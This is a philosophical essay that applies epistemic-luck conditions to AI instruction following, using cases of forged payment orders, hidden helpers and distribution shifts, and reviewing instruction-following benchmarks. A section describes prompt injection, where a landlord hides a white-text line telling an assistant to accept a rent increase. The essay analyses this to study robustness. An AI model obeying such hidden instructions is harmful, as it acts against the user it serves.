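The lucky reply fails adherence and method safety because she could easily have had only one faulty copy. If she could also easily have asked for German, the reply fails act safety, since one faulty copy would then have given her French. But the reply is sensitive, because if she had asked for English instead, neither fault would have mattered and she would have got English.

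If the company instead permanently installs the two faulty copies together, the errors cancel every time and the assistant meets all four conditions. It seems right to say that this assistant follows instructions. Its components use "German" as an odd internal code for French, but what it does still depends on what the user asks. Whether the original method was safe depends on how we describe it. "Reading and writing with these two copies" was safe, but "reading and writing with whichever copies the system picks" was not.

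### A genuine order among forgeries

In Goldman's most famous case, Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. The area is full of barn façades that he could not tell from real barns. Many philosophers think he does not know that he is looking at a barn. His eyes work properly and nothing intervenes between them and the barn, so his luck is environmental.

In an instruction-following version, a payment agent acts on messages from a manager. This week, forgers are sending most of the messages that carry her name, and the agent can't tell them from genuine ones. On Tuesday it receives a single message, which tells it to pay the plumber. The message is genuine, and the agent pays.

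The agent meets adherence because it pays whenever the manager orders it to. It is also sensitive, because if she had not sent the message, none would have arrived on Tuesday and the agent would not have paid. But it fails act safety, because it could easily have paid the plumber on a forged order. It can still meet method safety, which concerns whether the agent carries out the instructions it has. When only a forgery arrives, the agent has no genuine instruction to disobey, so it fails method safety only if the company has also told it to pay nothing without the manager's order.

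Not everyone accepts that façades always prevent knowledge. The encyclopedia describes a version where Henry (there called Jones) is on foot and the fakes are too far away for him to reach, so it is unclear whether he could easily have been wrong. The same is unclear for the payment agent if a filter would have stopped every forgery before it arrived. But an agent exposed to forged orders is unsafe to leave in charge of payments, whether or not it followed Tuesday's instruction.

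### A hidden helper

Pritchard's character Temp judges the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper who controls the thermostat makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the thermometer isn't responding to it.

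In another case, an assistant picks a language at random when a conversation opens. A hidden employee sees the choice and suggests a matching request to the user, such as "Answer in French", chosen so well that she always accepts it. Adherence, act safety and method safety all hold, because the request matches the assistant's choice in every nearby situation. On Pritchard's definition this compliance is not lucky, since it could not easily have failed.

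Sensitivity does detect the fault, as long as we hold history fixed until the request changes. By the time the user types, the assistant has already chosen French, so if she had ignored the suggestion and typed "Answer in English", she would still have got French. The usual way of assessing counterfactuals does not allow us to reason backwards from her request to its cause, so we cannot conclude that if she had asked for English, the assistant must have picked English earlier.

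The helper might instead correct the reply. Suppose the assistant writes in a random language and a hidden translator puts every reply into the language the user requested. The replies she receives meet all four conditions. The system follows her instructions if "the system" includes the translator. If it means only the assistant, the first draft was a guess and the compliance is due to the translator. Dung (2023) makes a similar distinction about goals in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, noting that people may be able to control an AI system so that it behaves as they want, even if its own goals differ from theirs.

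| Case | Sensitivity | Adherence | Act safety | Method safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, another language likely | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Matching habit, clashes not nearby | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Matching habit, clashes nearby | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two errors that happen to cancel | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Genuine order among forgeries | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes, unless a standing order forbids other payments |
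| Helper who adjusts the request | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Helper who corrects the reply | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No single condition detects every problem in the table, but sensitivity and act safety together detect all of them except the case of the helper who corrects the reply. Requiring both would also exclude some good systems, such as the honest assistant that would have told the truth without being asked.

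### Right actions with wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* claims to have found luck of this kind in language models. In its experiments, a model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, repeatedly looked at measurements of a program, proposed an explanation of what was limiting it, chose a change and saw the result. The model tried to make programs run faster by giving hints to a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, and, in a second task, adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier. An action counted as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation counted as successful if the measurement it concerned changed as predicted.

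| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler example, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the cache miss rate barely changed from 22.2%. The paper treats such successes as epistemic luck because the change worked for a different reason than the one the model gave.

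The results show that a model can act well and explain itself badly, but not that its success was lucky. Luck in Pritchard's sense depends on whether the action would have failed in nearby situations, and a wrong explanation doesn't settle that. A skilled carpenter may explain badly why her joints hold, even if they hold every time. The paper suggests that the compiler actions succeeded because the model's training data contained sound rules of thumb, in which case the success came from competence. The 72% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a random choice among the 12 hints would have helped. In CoinRun, a similar comparison showed that a 59% success rate was mostly accidental.

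An experiment in the paper's appendix, which varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, comes closer to testing for luck. When the number rose from five to ten, the share of successful actions fell from 50% to 0% on one program and rose from 0% to 40% on another. If such a small change can reverse the outcome, some of the successes may well have been fragile, although the paper reports high variance and part of the difference may be noise. None of these experiments tests sensitivity to the instruction, because the model had the same general task throughout each one.

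### Competence and explanation as alternatives

The paper's case for luck also relies on Ernest Sosa's later work, where he moved away from a simple safety condition. Sosa calls a performance *accurate* if it succeeds, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it succeeds because of the skill. If one gust blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second blows it back to the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. On this view, whether a success is lucky depends on what explains it, not on what would have happened in other situations.

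Aptness naturally explains the hidden helpers. Temp's beliefs are true because of the helper, so they don't show any skill of his. Pritchard came to accept that safety was not enough here, and also required that the person's success be due to her abilities. Aptness is less helpful with the forged orders. Sosa allows that someone like Henry can have an apt belief, since his eyesight explains why he is right, and by the same reasoning the agent's payment on Tuesday was apt. That may be the correct judgment of this one payment, but a company deciding whether to keep using the agent also needs to know how easily the agent could have obeyed a forger.

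Yamada gives a more detailed alternative, with five conditions for getting something right without accident. His conditions concern rules of the form "if C, judge that P". For instructions, the rule becomes "if C, do A", and the conditions are:

1. If C holds, the user has asked for A.
2. If the user has not asked for A, C does not hold.
3. If the system does A by this rule, C holds.
4. If C does not hold, the system does not do A by this rule.
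5. The truth of the first two conditions explains why the system uses the rule.

The first four are still modal, since Yamada assesses these conditionals over a range of nearby situations. They distinguish a bad rule from a good rule that is easy to misapply. If the payment agent's rule is "pay when a message carries the manager's name", the rule is bad this week. If its rule is "pay when the manager orders it", the rule is good, but forgeries make it easy to misapply.

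Yamada argues against safety with a case much like the Halloween party. Lucy checks her bank balance online and correctly believes that she can pay her rent. Garrett, a bank employee, had planned to steal a little from every account that day and falsify the balances, but he dropped the plan after checking an old lottery ticket on a whim and finding that he had won. Lucy could easily have been wrong, yet Yamada thinks she knows her balance because the bank's system was working properly. The case gives explanation little advantage over safety, because Yamada has to leave out the situations in which Garrett went ahead to satisfy his own first condition, and he admits that a defender of safety could leave them out too.

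The fifth condition makes explanation essential. Luke has two scales that disagree, so he tosses a coin to choose between them and always uses the blue one afterwards, which happens to be accurate. His readings are now dependably right, but Yamada denies that he knows his weight, because the scale's accuracy had nothing to do with why he chose it. Kelly Becker defends modal conditions by counting the coin toss as part of Luke's method, which could then easily have led him to the bad scale. Yamada finds this an unnatural way to describe how Luke weighs himself.

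Whatever we think about Luke, his case doesn't carry over well to instructions. Suppose a company tosses a coin to choose between an assistant that uses the requested language and one that copies the letter's language, and gets the first. The company was lucky and may have no good reason to trust the assistant, but the assistant still follows users' instructions. The fifth condition therefore seems too strong as a test of whether a system follows instructions.

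It also seems too weak, because training can make a mere habit satisfy it. Yamada suggests that people may rely on perception and memory because ancestors who used accurate methods were more likely to survive, so the methods' accuracy helps explain why we have them. Rewards in training could similarly establish the letter-copying habit if French letters always came with requests for French during training. The match between letters and requests would then explain why the assistant uses its rule. In an office where they still match, the habit system meets all five of Yamada's conditions while ignoring every request.

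This habit raises a similar difficulty for aptness. The system's French reply does take skill, since the system must recognise the letter's language and write well in it. To deny that the reply was apt, Sosa's defender would have to say that this is the wrong skill and that following an instruction requires the ability to write in whichever language the user requests. But whether the system has that ability depends on what it would do if she requested another language. A defender of modal conditions can therefore accept that competence is what excludes luck, but argue that sensitivity and method safety are needed to say which competence the system has.

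## Which situations count as relevantly similar

The same habit system is safe in one office and unsafe in another, depending on whether a French letter could easily have come with a request for English. Anyone who applies the conditions therefore has to decide which situations count as nearby. Peter Baumann, whom Bogardus quotes, found it remarkable that philosophers who propose such conditions usually don't ask what determines closeness. For an AI system, closeness depends partly on what stays the same between situations and partly on how far everything else may vary.

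### What stays fixed

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a language model in use as a core function surrounded by other software. A tokenizer turns the typed text into a list of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The core function takes this list and scores every token that could come next. A sampling procedure then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The company may also add standing instructions, filters that block unwanted requests or replies, and tools that the model can call.

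Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat everything else, which they call scaffolding, as background conditions. Researchers often change the scaffolding when they evaluate a model, which can improve its results considerably. But Harding and Sharadin regard the line between model and scaffolding as largely conventional. They think it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same across all evaluations of that model. When the scaffolding becomes very complex, as when software chains together many calls to a language model, they think it appropriate to call the whole arrangement a new model.

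A system's core function has no reliability rate until someone specifies the sampling procedure. Take the heeding system, which takes its language from the request but uses the wrong one 5% of the time. Suppose that after a request for French, its core function assigns a 95% probability to a French reply and 5% to an English one. If the software always picks the most likely option, the user always gets French. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, she gets English 5% of the time, even though the core function is the same in both products.

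A researcher comparing several models could reasonably blame the slips on the test conditions. The user can't, because she has no control over the sampling and the company uses the same procedure in every conversation. By Harding and Sharadin's rule, the procedure is therefore part of the system she relies on. Similarly, they would normally vary only the prompts to find out what a model can do in a particular commercial web application, since the developer controls everything else.

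They also imagine a filter that catches every harmful reply before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such replies, but the model and filter together can't deliver one. The hidden translator from the earlier example is likewise part of the system if she is always there. If she is sometimes absent, the neighbourhood includes days without her, and on those days the user may get a reply in any language.

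Model updates are harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin count a model that has had further training as a different model, so a test of the March version is not strictly a test of the April version. But users rely on a product that keeps its name when the company replaces the model. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) discusses institutions that depend on risk models and warns that a correct conclusion can be fragile if nearby changes in the data or the type of model would have led to false reassurance. On that view, situations involving other versions of the model count as relevantly similar. Whether to include them seems to depend on the decision at hand. They matter to someone deciding whether to renew her subscription, though they have no bearing on whether yesterday's reply was lucky.

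### How finely to divide methods

Even with the system fixed, there are many ways to describe the method it used to produce a reply. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it first arose for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) discusses someone who sees a maple tree through a window and believes it is a maple. Her belief comes from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from recognising the look of maple leaves, which is much more reliable, and from judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is transparent. All three descriptions are true, so reliabilism doesn't determine whether her belief is justified until someone chooses between them.

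Method safety has the same problem. For the assistant that follows language requests unless the pasted letter is longer than forty pages, "replying to pasted letters" is an unsafe method if long letters could easily arrive, while "replying to letters of up to forty pages" is safe. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives an example of an even narrower description, "visual perception under favorable conditions at this very place and time". The equivalent for the assistant is "replying to this very prompt with this very random draw". That method has only one instance, so it is safe whenever the assistant complies, even if the reply was a pure guess. At the other extreme, "predicting the next token" covers everything a language model does, so a mistake in a poem would count against its handling of letters.

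Williamson prefers narrow descriptions of methods. One reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that conditions can change gradually. Suppose someone looks at a pencil on a desk, then walks slowly backwards until it is only a blur. If looking from nearby and looking from far away were the same method, her mistakes at a distance would mean that she didn't know about the pencil when it was right in front of her. An assistant may also get gradually worse at following a request as letters get longer, in which case its failures on long leases shouldn't count against its handling of a single page.

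Williamson also lets methods differ in ways that the person using them can't detect. For example, someone might infer from a wedding ring that its wearer is married. If one wearer always puts her ring on and another often forgets, inferring from the first ring and inferring from the second count as different methods, whether or not the observer knows about the wearers' habits. But Nozick held that a difference in method must be accessible to the person using it. Pritchard sides with Williamson here because people can be wrong about which method they are using.

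This disagreement affects the payment agent that received one genuine order in a week of forgeries. If methods can differ undetectably, then acting on the manager's message and acting on a forger's message are different methods. The forgeries then no longer count against the genuine payment, so the agent passes act safety relative to its method. This may be a fair judgment of that one payment, but it doesn't help the company, which can't tell the agent to use only the good method.

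When deciding whether to rely on a system, it seems better to separate methods only where the person relying on it can act on the difference. A property firm can count pages and send long leases to a human translator, so it may treat short and long documents separately. It can't sort genuine orders from perfect forgeries, so it should treat them together. This differs from Nozick's requirement because it depends on whether the firm can tell the cases apart, even if the assistant can't.

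### Another draw on the same prompt

The neighbourhood should at least include the same prompt with a different random draw. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio use the term *branching possibilities* for worlds that share the actual world's whole history up to a certain time and may differ only afterwards. Just before the assistant picks its first word, there is a branching possibility for each word it might pick. The user, the letter, the request and the core function are the same in all of them. Another draw is the nearest alternative because, unlike a reworded request or a different letter, it requires no difference in the past. The exception is a draw with a minute chance of happening, since Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio deny that every branching possibility is close.

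Many programs make apparently random draws by calculating a series of numbers from a starting number, called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same series, so a different reply requires a different seed, which may depend on the exact moment the user pressed Enter. Testers sometimes fix the seed so that others can repeat their results. This helps with finding bugs, but it removes the nearest alternatives from the test. An assistant that would wrongly answer in English on one seed in twenty could still comply throughout such a test.

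The neighbourhood also includes situations with a different past, such as one where another letter arrived that morning. A tester who only repeats one prompt therefore covers only part of the neighbourhood.

### Distance between inputs

Computers represent their inputs as numbers, so one could try to calculate how similar two inputs are. Jonathan Vandenburgh considers this proposal for image classifiers in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. An image is a grid of colour values, so the distance between two images could be the average difference between their corresponding values. The similar situations would then be those whose distance from the actual one is below some small number ε.

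Vandenburgh has two objections to measuring how similar two situations are by the distance between images, both about a system that detects Covid in chest x-rays. First, if the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would have been almost the same, but the distance between the images could be very large because the pixel values would no longer line up. Second, someone could hack the hospital's records and replace the x-ray of a patient who doesn't have Covid with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The distance between the two patients' images would then be zero, even though a great deal would have to change to get from one situation to the other.

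Vandenburgh's example comes from a study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which a Covid detector relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders. That space happened to differ between the x-ray collections that supplied the Covid and non-Covid images. The detector might therefore fail when a patient stands differently. This is a nearby case, but a neighbourhood defined by distance between images could exclude it.

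Both objections also apply to instructions. "Answer in French" and "The landlord only reads French, so write to him in that" are the same request but share only two words. "Don't answer in French" adds one word to the first and has the opposite meaning. Comparing meanings instead of words would improve the measure, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the hacked record. Suppose an intruder sits down at the user's laptop, pastes in her letter and types "Answer in French". The prompt is identical to the one she would have typed, but she has given no instruction. A measure that compares only prompts cannot distinguish the two situations, because they differ only in who typed the prompt.

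### Probability of occurring in use

Vandenburgh prefers to use probability to measure which possibilities are nearby. Suppose a detector recognises Covid but also mistakes SARS for it. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby when its probability, given a diagnosis of Covid, is above some threshold. Where SARS is very rare, the detector's diagnoses of Covid can therefore be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, they are all unsafe, including the correct ones, because a patient who has Covid could easily have been one who has SARS.

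Suppose the detector flags every patient with Covid or SARS and nobody else. One hospital has 999 Covid patients and one SARS patient, so 0.1% of its flagged patients have SARS. Another has 80 Covid patients and 20 SARS patients, so 20% do. With a threshold of 5%, SARS is a nearby possibility only in the second hospital. For act safety, the equivalent figure is the share of French replies that nobody asked for.

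The result depends on how much detail goes into describing a possibility. "The patient has SARS" has a probability of 20% in the second hospital. "The patient has SARS, is 43 years old and arrived on a Tuesday" might have a probability of 0.1%, and enough detail would push the probability of any error below the threshold. The generality problem therefore arises for situations as well as methods. Someone has to decide in advance which differences between patients, or between requests, justify treating them as separate possibilities.

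Vandenburgh argues in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* that overall similarity is the wrong standard. In the paper's example, only Jake or Barbara could have stolen a phone. Suppose men commit nine in ten such thefts, and the owner correctly concludes from this that Jake did it. If Barbara is so rich that she would never think of stealing, there is no nearby world where she is the thief. The owner's belief is then safe, but a statistic about men doesn't give the owner knowledge about Jake.

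Vandenburgh's alternative is based on the causal connections between the evidence and the fact. An error breaks such a connection, as when a rock looks like a sheep, and it matters only if it is likely or actually happens. But anything that the evidence isn't causally connected to may vary freely, even in improbable ways.

We can apply this to the habit system by treating its French reply as evidence that the user asked for French. Suppose she asks for French because her landlord wrote in French. The letter's language then causes both her request and the reply, so a possible clash between them counts against the system only if it is likely. Now suppose she always asks for French because she is practising it, and her landlord happens to write in French too. Nothing connects her request to the reply, so the possibility that she asked for English counts against the system even if it is very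 improbable. The habit system therefore fails causal safety when the match is a coincidence but can pass when the match has a common cause, although it ignores her request in both cases.

### How little would have to change

Pritchard measures how close a possible situation is by how much would have to change for it to occur, so he counts a lottery win as close even though it is improbable. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) applies this to danger, arguing that if everyone had to enter a lottery whose winner dies horribly, each person would be at high risk. The Philosophers' Magazine makes the same point with Alex Honnold, who climbed El Capitan without ropes. A fall may be improbable for such a skilled climber, but nothing would stop it from killing him.

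The measure also explains why people want safeguards. Pritchard thinks a disaster can be close when a nuclear power station has only one safety system, even if that system very rarely fails. Adding a backup makes the disaster both less likely and more distant, because more has to go wrong.

Suppose one payment agent sends money to the wrong account once in a million payments. Another makes this mistake once in a thousand payments, but a separate check catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. Wrong payments are equally probable with both agents, but more distant with the second on Pritchard's measure. It isn't obvious that a customer should care, since she would lose the same amount on average. The company has a practical reason to prefer the second agent. Over a million payments, the check will catch about 999 mistakes, so the company can learn how often the agent errs and whether it is getting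 worse. With the first agent, the company may learn nothing until money goes to the wrong account.

This measure is difficult to apply to the habit system because how close a clash is depends on which differences we count. Typing "English" instead of "French" is a very small change, so if we count only what the user types, a clash would always seem close, and the system would seem unsafe even in an office where clashes never happen. We could also count the differences that would have led her to type "English". If the landlord reads only French, she would have asked for English only if he had learned it or she had misunderstood him. Pritchard's idea that a possibility is distant when a great deal would have to change for it to happen suggests counting both.

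The table compares the three measures, assuming that the user actually typed "Answer in French".

| Alternative situation | Distance between inputs | Probability in use | How much would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, another random draw | None | Depends on the sampling procedure | Almost nothing |
| Same request in quite different words | Often large | High | Little |
| Same prompt, typed by an intruder | None | Very low | A lot |
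| Same letter, request for English | Small | Depends on the office | One word, or her reasons as well |

Probability seems the best of these measures for someone who has to rely on a system and has good records of how people use it, but often there are no such records. Pritchard distinguishes the actual level of risk from the best assessment someone can make with limited information, and thinks his account can guide that assessment by showing which facts to look for. A company with a new assistant may not know how often letters in French will come with requests for English. But it can ask what would have to be true for that to happen, and it will soon think of bilingual landlords.

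### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix it meets in use. The arrival of many SARS patients is an example. With instructions, both the circumstances and the requests can change, and so can the way they go together:

- **Shift in circumstances:** the mix of letters changes, but people with a given kind of letter ask for the same things as before.
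- **Shift in instructions:** the mix of requests changes, but each request comes with the same kinds of letter as before.
- **Shift in correlation:** the mix of letters and the mix of requests both stay the same, but they go together differently.

Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the letter and the requested reply are always in the same language, French in 800 and English in 200. If an English company buys many of the buildings, more letters arrive in English and users ask for English replies to them, which is a shift in circumstances. If instead many users learn enough French to answer their French letters themselves, a smaller share of the remaining requests are for French, which is a shift in instructions. If a translation bureau starts using the assistant, the language of the bureau's letters doesn't indicate which language the client wants. This is a shift in correlation if the overall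 numbers of French and English letters and requests stay the same.

| Mix of 1,000 conversations | Both French | Both English | Languages clash | Habit system complies | Heeding system complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Shift in circumstances | 400 | 600 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Shift in instructions | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Shift in correlation | 640 | 40 | 320 | 68% | 95% |

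The last row assumes that letters and requests are independent. French makes up 80% of each, so both are French in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of conversations and both are English in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The habit system complies in those 68% and fails in the rest. Only the shift in correlation reveals this failure, because only that shift produces letters and requests in different languages. A company that monitored the languages of letters and requests separately would see no change, even though almost a third of its users had started getting output in the wrong language.

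This result depends on a perfect match at the start. In the earlier example with 10,000 conversations, half of the 200 English letters came with requests for French. If English letters rose to half of the total and users otherwise behaved as before, the habit system's reliability rate would fall from 98% to about 74.5%. This shift in circumstances causes more failures by making an existing kind of clash more common. The CoinRun agent had no such clashes in training, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, which was a shift in correlation.

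Different kinds of shift expose different faults. If the landlord starts enclosing leases, which is a shift in circumstances, the assistant that loses track after forty pages will start to fail. The assistant in Perpignan that treats a request for Catalan as one for French will do well until more people ask for Catalan, which is a shift in instructions. A system can therefore cope with large shifts of one kind and fail under a small shift of another, so describing it as "robust to distribution shift" is not very informative without specifying the kind.

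### Whether hostile inputs are nearby

Some shifts are deliberate. Vandenburgh cites research in which altering a single pixel changed how a classifier labelled an image. An attacker can similarly manipulate an assistant by hiding instructions in the text it reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. For example, a landlord might add a line in white type on a white background telling any AI system to accept the rent increase. The user would not see it, but the assistant might obey it.

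In Vandenburgh's view, such inputs count as nearby only where an attack is sufficiently likely. People are easy to deceive too. Most zoo visitors wouldn't notice if the zebras were painted mules, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras because nobody is likely to attempt the deception. A company can therefore protect a fragile system by keeping attackers away from it instead of making it resist every attack. Vandenburgh allows in a footnote that greater resistance may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are likely to be sophisticated, as on social media.

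We have good reasons to count hostile inputs as nearby more often than this. On Pritchard's measure, an attack can be close even if it is improbable. The landlord is already sending the letter and would only have to add a sentence. If nothing between the letter and the assistant would stop that sentence from working, the situation resembles a power station with no backup.

An attack is also more likely if it would succeed. Vandenburgh notes in another context that people may change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works, which can make it perform worse. If landlords discover that a hidden line gets their rent increases accepted, more of them will use it. Attacks may have been rare last year only because nobody had found the weakness yet, so a low past rate is poor evidence that they will stay rare.

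The faults that attacks reveal can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. A user might paste in a letter from an honest landlord that ends with "Please reply in English", and type "Answer in French". An assistant that follows instructions in pasted text would write in English. The hidden line about the rent would expose the same fault.

Still, Vandenburgh is right that we can't require a system to withstand every possible attack, since no person could meet that standard either. The practical disagreement is also smaller than it seems. An assistant that reads letters, emails or web pages from strangers is in much the same position as one on social media, because its owner can't control what strangers write. It falls under Vandenburgh's own exception if sophisticated attackers have a reason to target it. But if an assistant reads only documents written inside one small firm, it seems reasonable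 to treat hostile inputs as remote.

### Williamson's warning and declared operating ranges

All of these measures require judgment, such as where to set a threshold, which level of description to use or how far back a change has to go. Williamson thinks this is unavoidable, and he uses judgments about knowledge to help decide which cases are similar enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns that anyone applying the condition without relying on the idea of knowledge "would very likely get it wrong". 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, which discusses John Hawthorne's criticisms of Williamson, describes the resulting theory as illuminating rather than directly testable.

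Lewis's account of counterfactuals has a similar feature. Bogardus recalls the standard example that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This conditional seems true, but a world where a wire fails and nothing happens is much more like ours than one where civilisation ends, so the ordinary idea of similarity would make it false. Lewis responded by starting with conditionals whose truth is clear and then looking for a kind of similarity that fits them.

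This order can cause trouble when people disagree about an AI system. Suppose a company says that the habit system follows instructions, and a user shows that it answers French letters in French even when she asks for English. The company replies that her test isn't relevantly similar to normal use. She answers that it obviously is, because it shows the system ignoring what she typed. Both choose the neighbourhood to fit what they already believe, and the company could dismiss any future failure in the same way.

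One remedy is for the company to declare an *operating range* before anyone runs the tests. Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model can do in a particular setting suggests what the declaration might include. They would specify the tasks the model will face, which conditions stay fixed and which can vary, and then consider only changes it could actually encounter. For the assistant, the range might cover letters of up to forty pages in French or English, requests for output in either language whatever the language of the letter, ordinary variations in wording, the sampling procedure as installed, and letters from strangers that may contain hidden instructions. Any failure inside the range then counts, whatever the company thinks of it afterwards.

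Such a declaration prevents the company from moving the boundary to excuse a failure, but it doesn't show that the boundary was right. Harding and Sharadin describe Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised which vases are genuine. An auctioneer who sells only those vases can safely employ him, even though he couldn't judge a new one. A company could likewise declare a range in which the letter and the request are always in the same language. The habit system would comply every time, and the company's claim about it would be true.

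This is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to rely on the system. She can compare the declared range with the letters she receives and the requests she expects to make, without deciding whether the system "really" follows instructions. She can also rely on it to different degrees. Assa distinguishes assurance strong enough for certification from a working commitment that justifies action while the evidence is incomplete. A firm might let the assistant send replies by itself within the tested range and have a person check any replies outside it.

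Williamson's warning still applies to the question of whether the system follows instructions. Which situations matter here depends on what following an instruction involves, so records of how people use the assistant can't establish it. If following an instruction involves taking the reply's language from the request, the range has to include French letters with requests for English replies, however rare, because following the request and copying the letter's language lead to different replies in those cases.

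## Tests that reword the request or disturb the surroundings

After a company declares an operating range, someone has to test the system on cases inside it. A common method is the *meaning-preserving test*, which changes the wording of the request or its surroundings but not what is asked. The tester might type "Reply in French, please" instead of "Answer in French", or paste in a longer letter, and check that the reply is still in French.

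To run such a test, the tester writes variants of an original prompt, or has a language model write them. She checks that each variant still asks for the same thing, then runs the system on all of them and scores the results. Mistakes in checking or scoring can make a good system look unreliable. Suppose the original prompt asks for a letter in French. If a variant accidentally asks for German, a correct reply in German would be scored as a failure. A scoring program that checks only for the word "Bonjour" would also reject a French letter that begins "Monsieur".

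A pass supports adherence, and also part of method safety if the tester repeats the test with many different requests. It can't support sensitivity, because the tester never removes the request. It also doesn't support act safety, because when every prompt asks for French, every French reply must be to a prompt that asked for it.

### Ten versions of each request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built a test of this kind from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts. Each IFEval prompt contains requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a reply only in Korean or an answer without commas. Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine variants of each prompt, so each of the 541 cases in their benchmark, IFEval++, has ten versions. The nine variants are of three kinds, with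 three of each. If the original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, the variants look like this:

- **Rephrasing:** the prompt asks for the same post, of at least 400 words, in other words.
- **Added distractor:** the prompt keeps the original request and adds a compatible one, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The scoring program ignores the addition.
- **Reconfiguration:** the prompt asks for around 450 words instead of at least 400. Where a requirement has no number or other setting to change, the variant changes the task and keeps the requirement.

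Only the rephrasings strictly preserve the meaning. A distractor adds a second request, and a reconfiguration changes the original one, so a score over all ten versions mixes adherence with part of method safety. Reconfigurations don't necessarily test sensitivity, because a system that always wrote 450-word posts would meet both "at least 400" and "around 450".

Dong and colleagues checked the variants with another language model, GPT-5-mini. They put the scoring program's code in its prompt so that it could judge whether a variant asked for what the program would measure. They tested this checker on 3,000 variants with deliberate errors, and it caught 2,997. They also found mistakes in IFEval itself, including an original prompt that told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas.

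Their measure, *reliable@k*, gives a case one point only if the system passes all k versions:

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to versions 1 to k all pass, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average over the 541 cases. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, including the best and worst in each of their two groups, proprietary and open-source:

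| Model | Original only | With 3 rephrasings | With 3 distractors | With 3 reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The rephrasing column is the best evidence about adherence, and scores fall least there. Much of GPT-5's drop to 78.4% therefore comes from changes that go beyond wording. The models' ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among the 26 open-source models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions.

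Replying in a named language is the requirement closest to the French letter. GPT-5 used the right language in 98.3% of its responses, but in all ten versions for only 83.3% of cases. If each response had an independent 1.7% chance of error, about 84% of cases would have passed all ten, since 0.983 to the tenth power is 0.84. The errors were therefore scattered over many cases. When asked to write entirely in capital letters, GPT-5 did so in 80.4% of responses and in all ten versions for 44.0% of cases, whereas independent errors would have left only 11%. Those failures were concentrated in particular cases, which makes them easier to learn about and avoid.

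In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts that set a word count and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around", which made 10,944 prompts. They gave these to Qwen3-8B, a small open-source model from Alibaba. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too, and both models did worst with "around".

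### Ten draws on one prompt

Another measure, *pass^k*, repeats a single prompt. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and it is the probability that k separate attempts at the same prompt all succeed. It covers the nearest alternatives to an actual response, those where only the random draw differs, and reliable@k covers some that are slightly further away. Dong and colleagues normally made each model choose its highest-weighted next token when they measured reliable@k, so random draws played little part in the scores above. For comparison, they also ran four models ten times on each original prompt with random sampling:

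| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, ten attempts (pass^10) | Ten versions (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

All four models did worse across ten versions than across ten attempts at one version. Some of this gap may exist because the distractors and reconfigurations are harder than the original prompts, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

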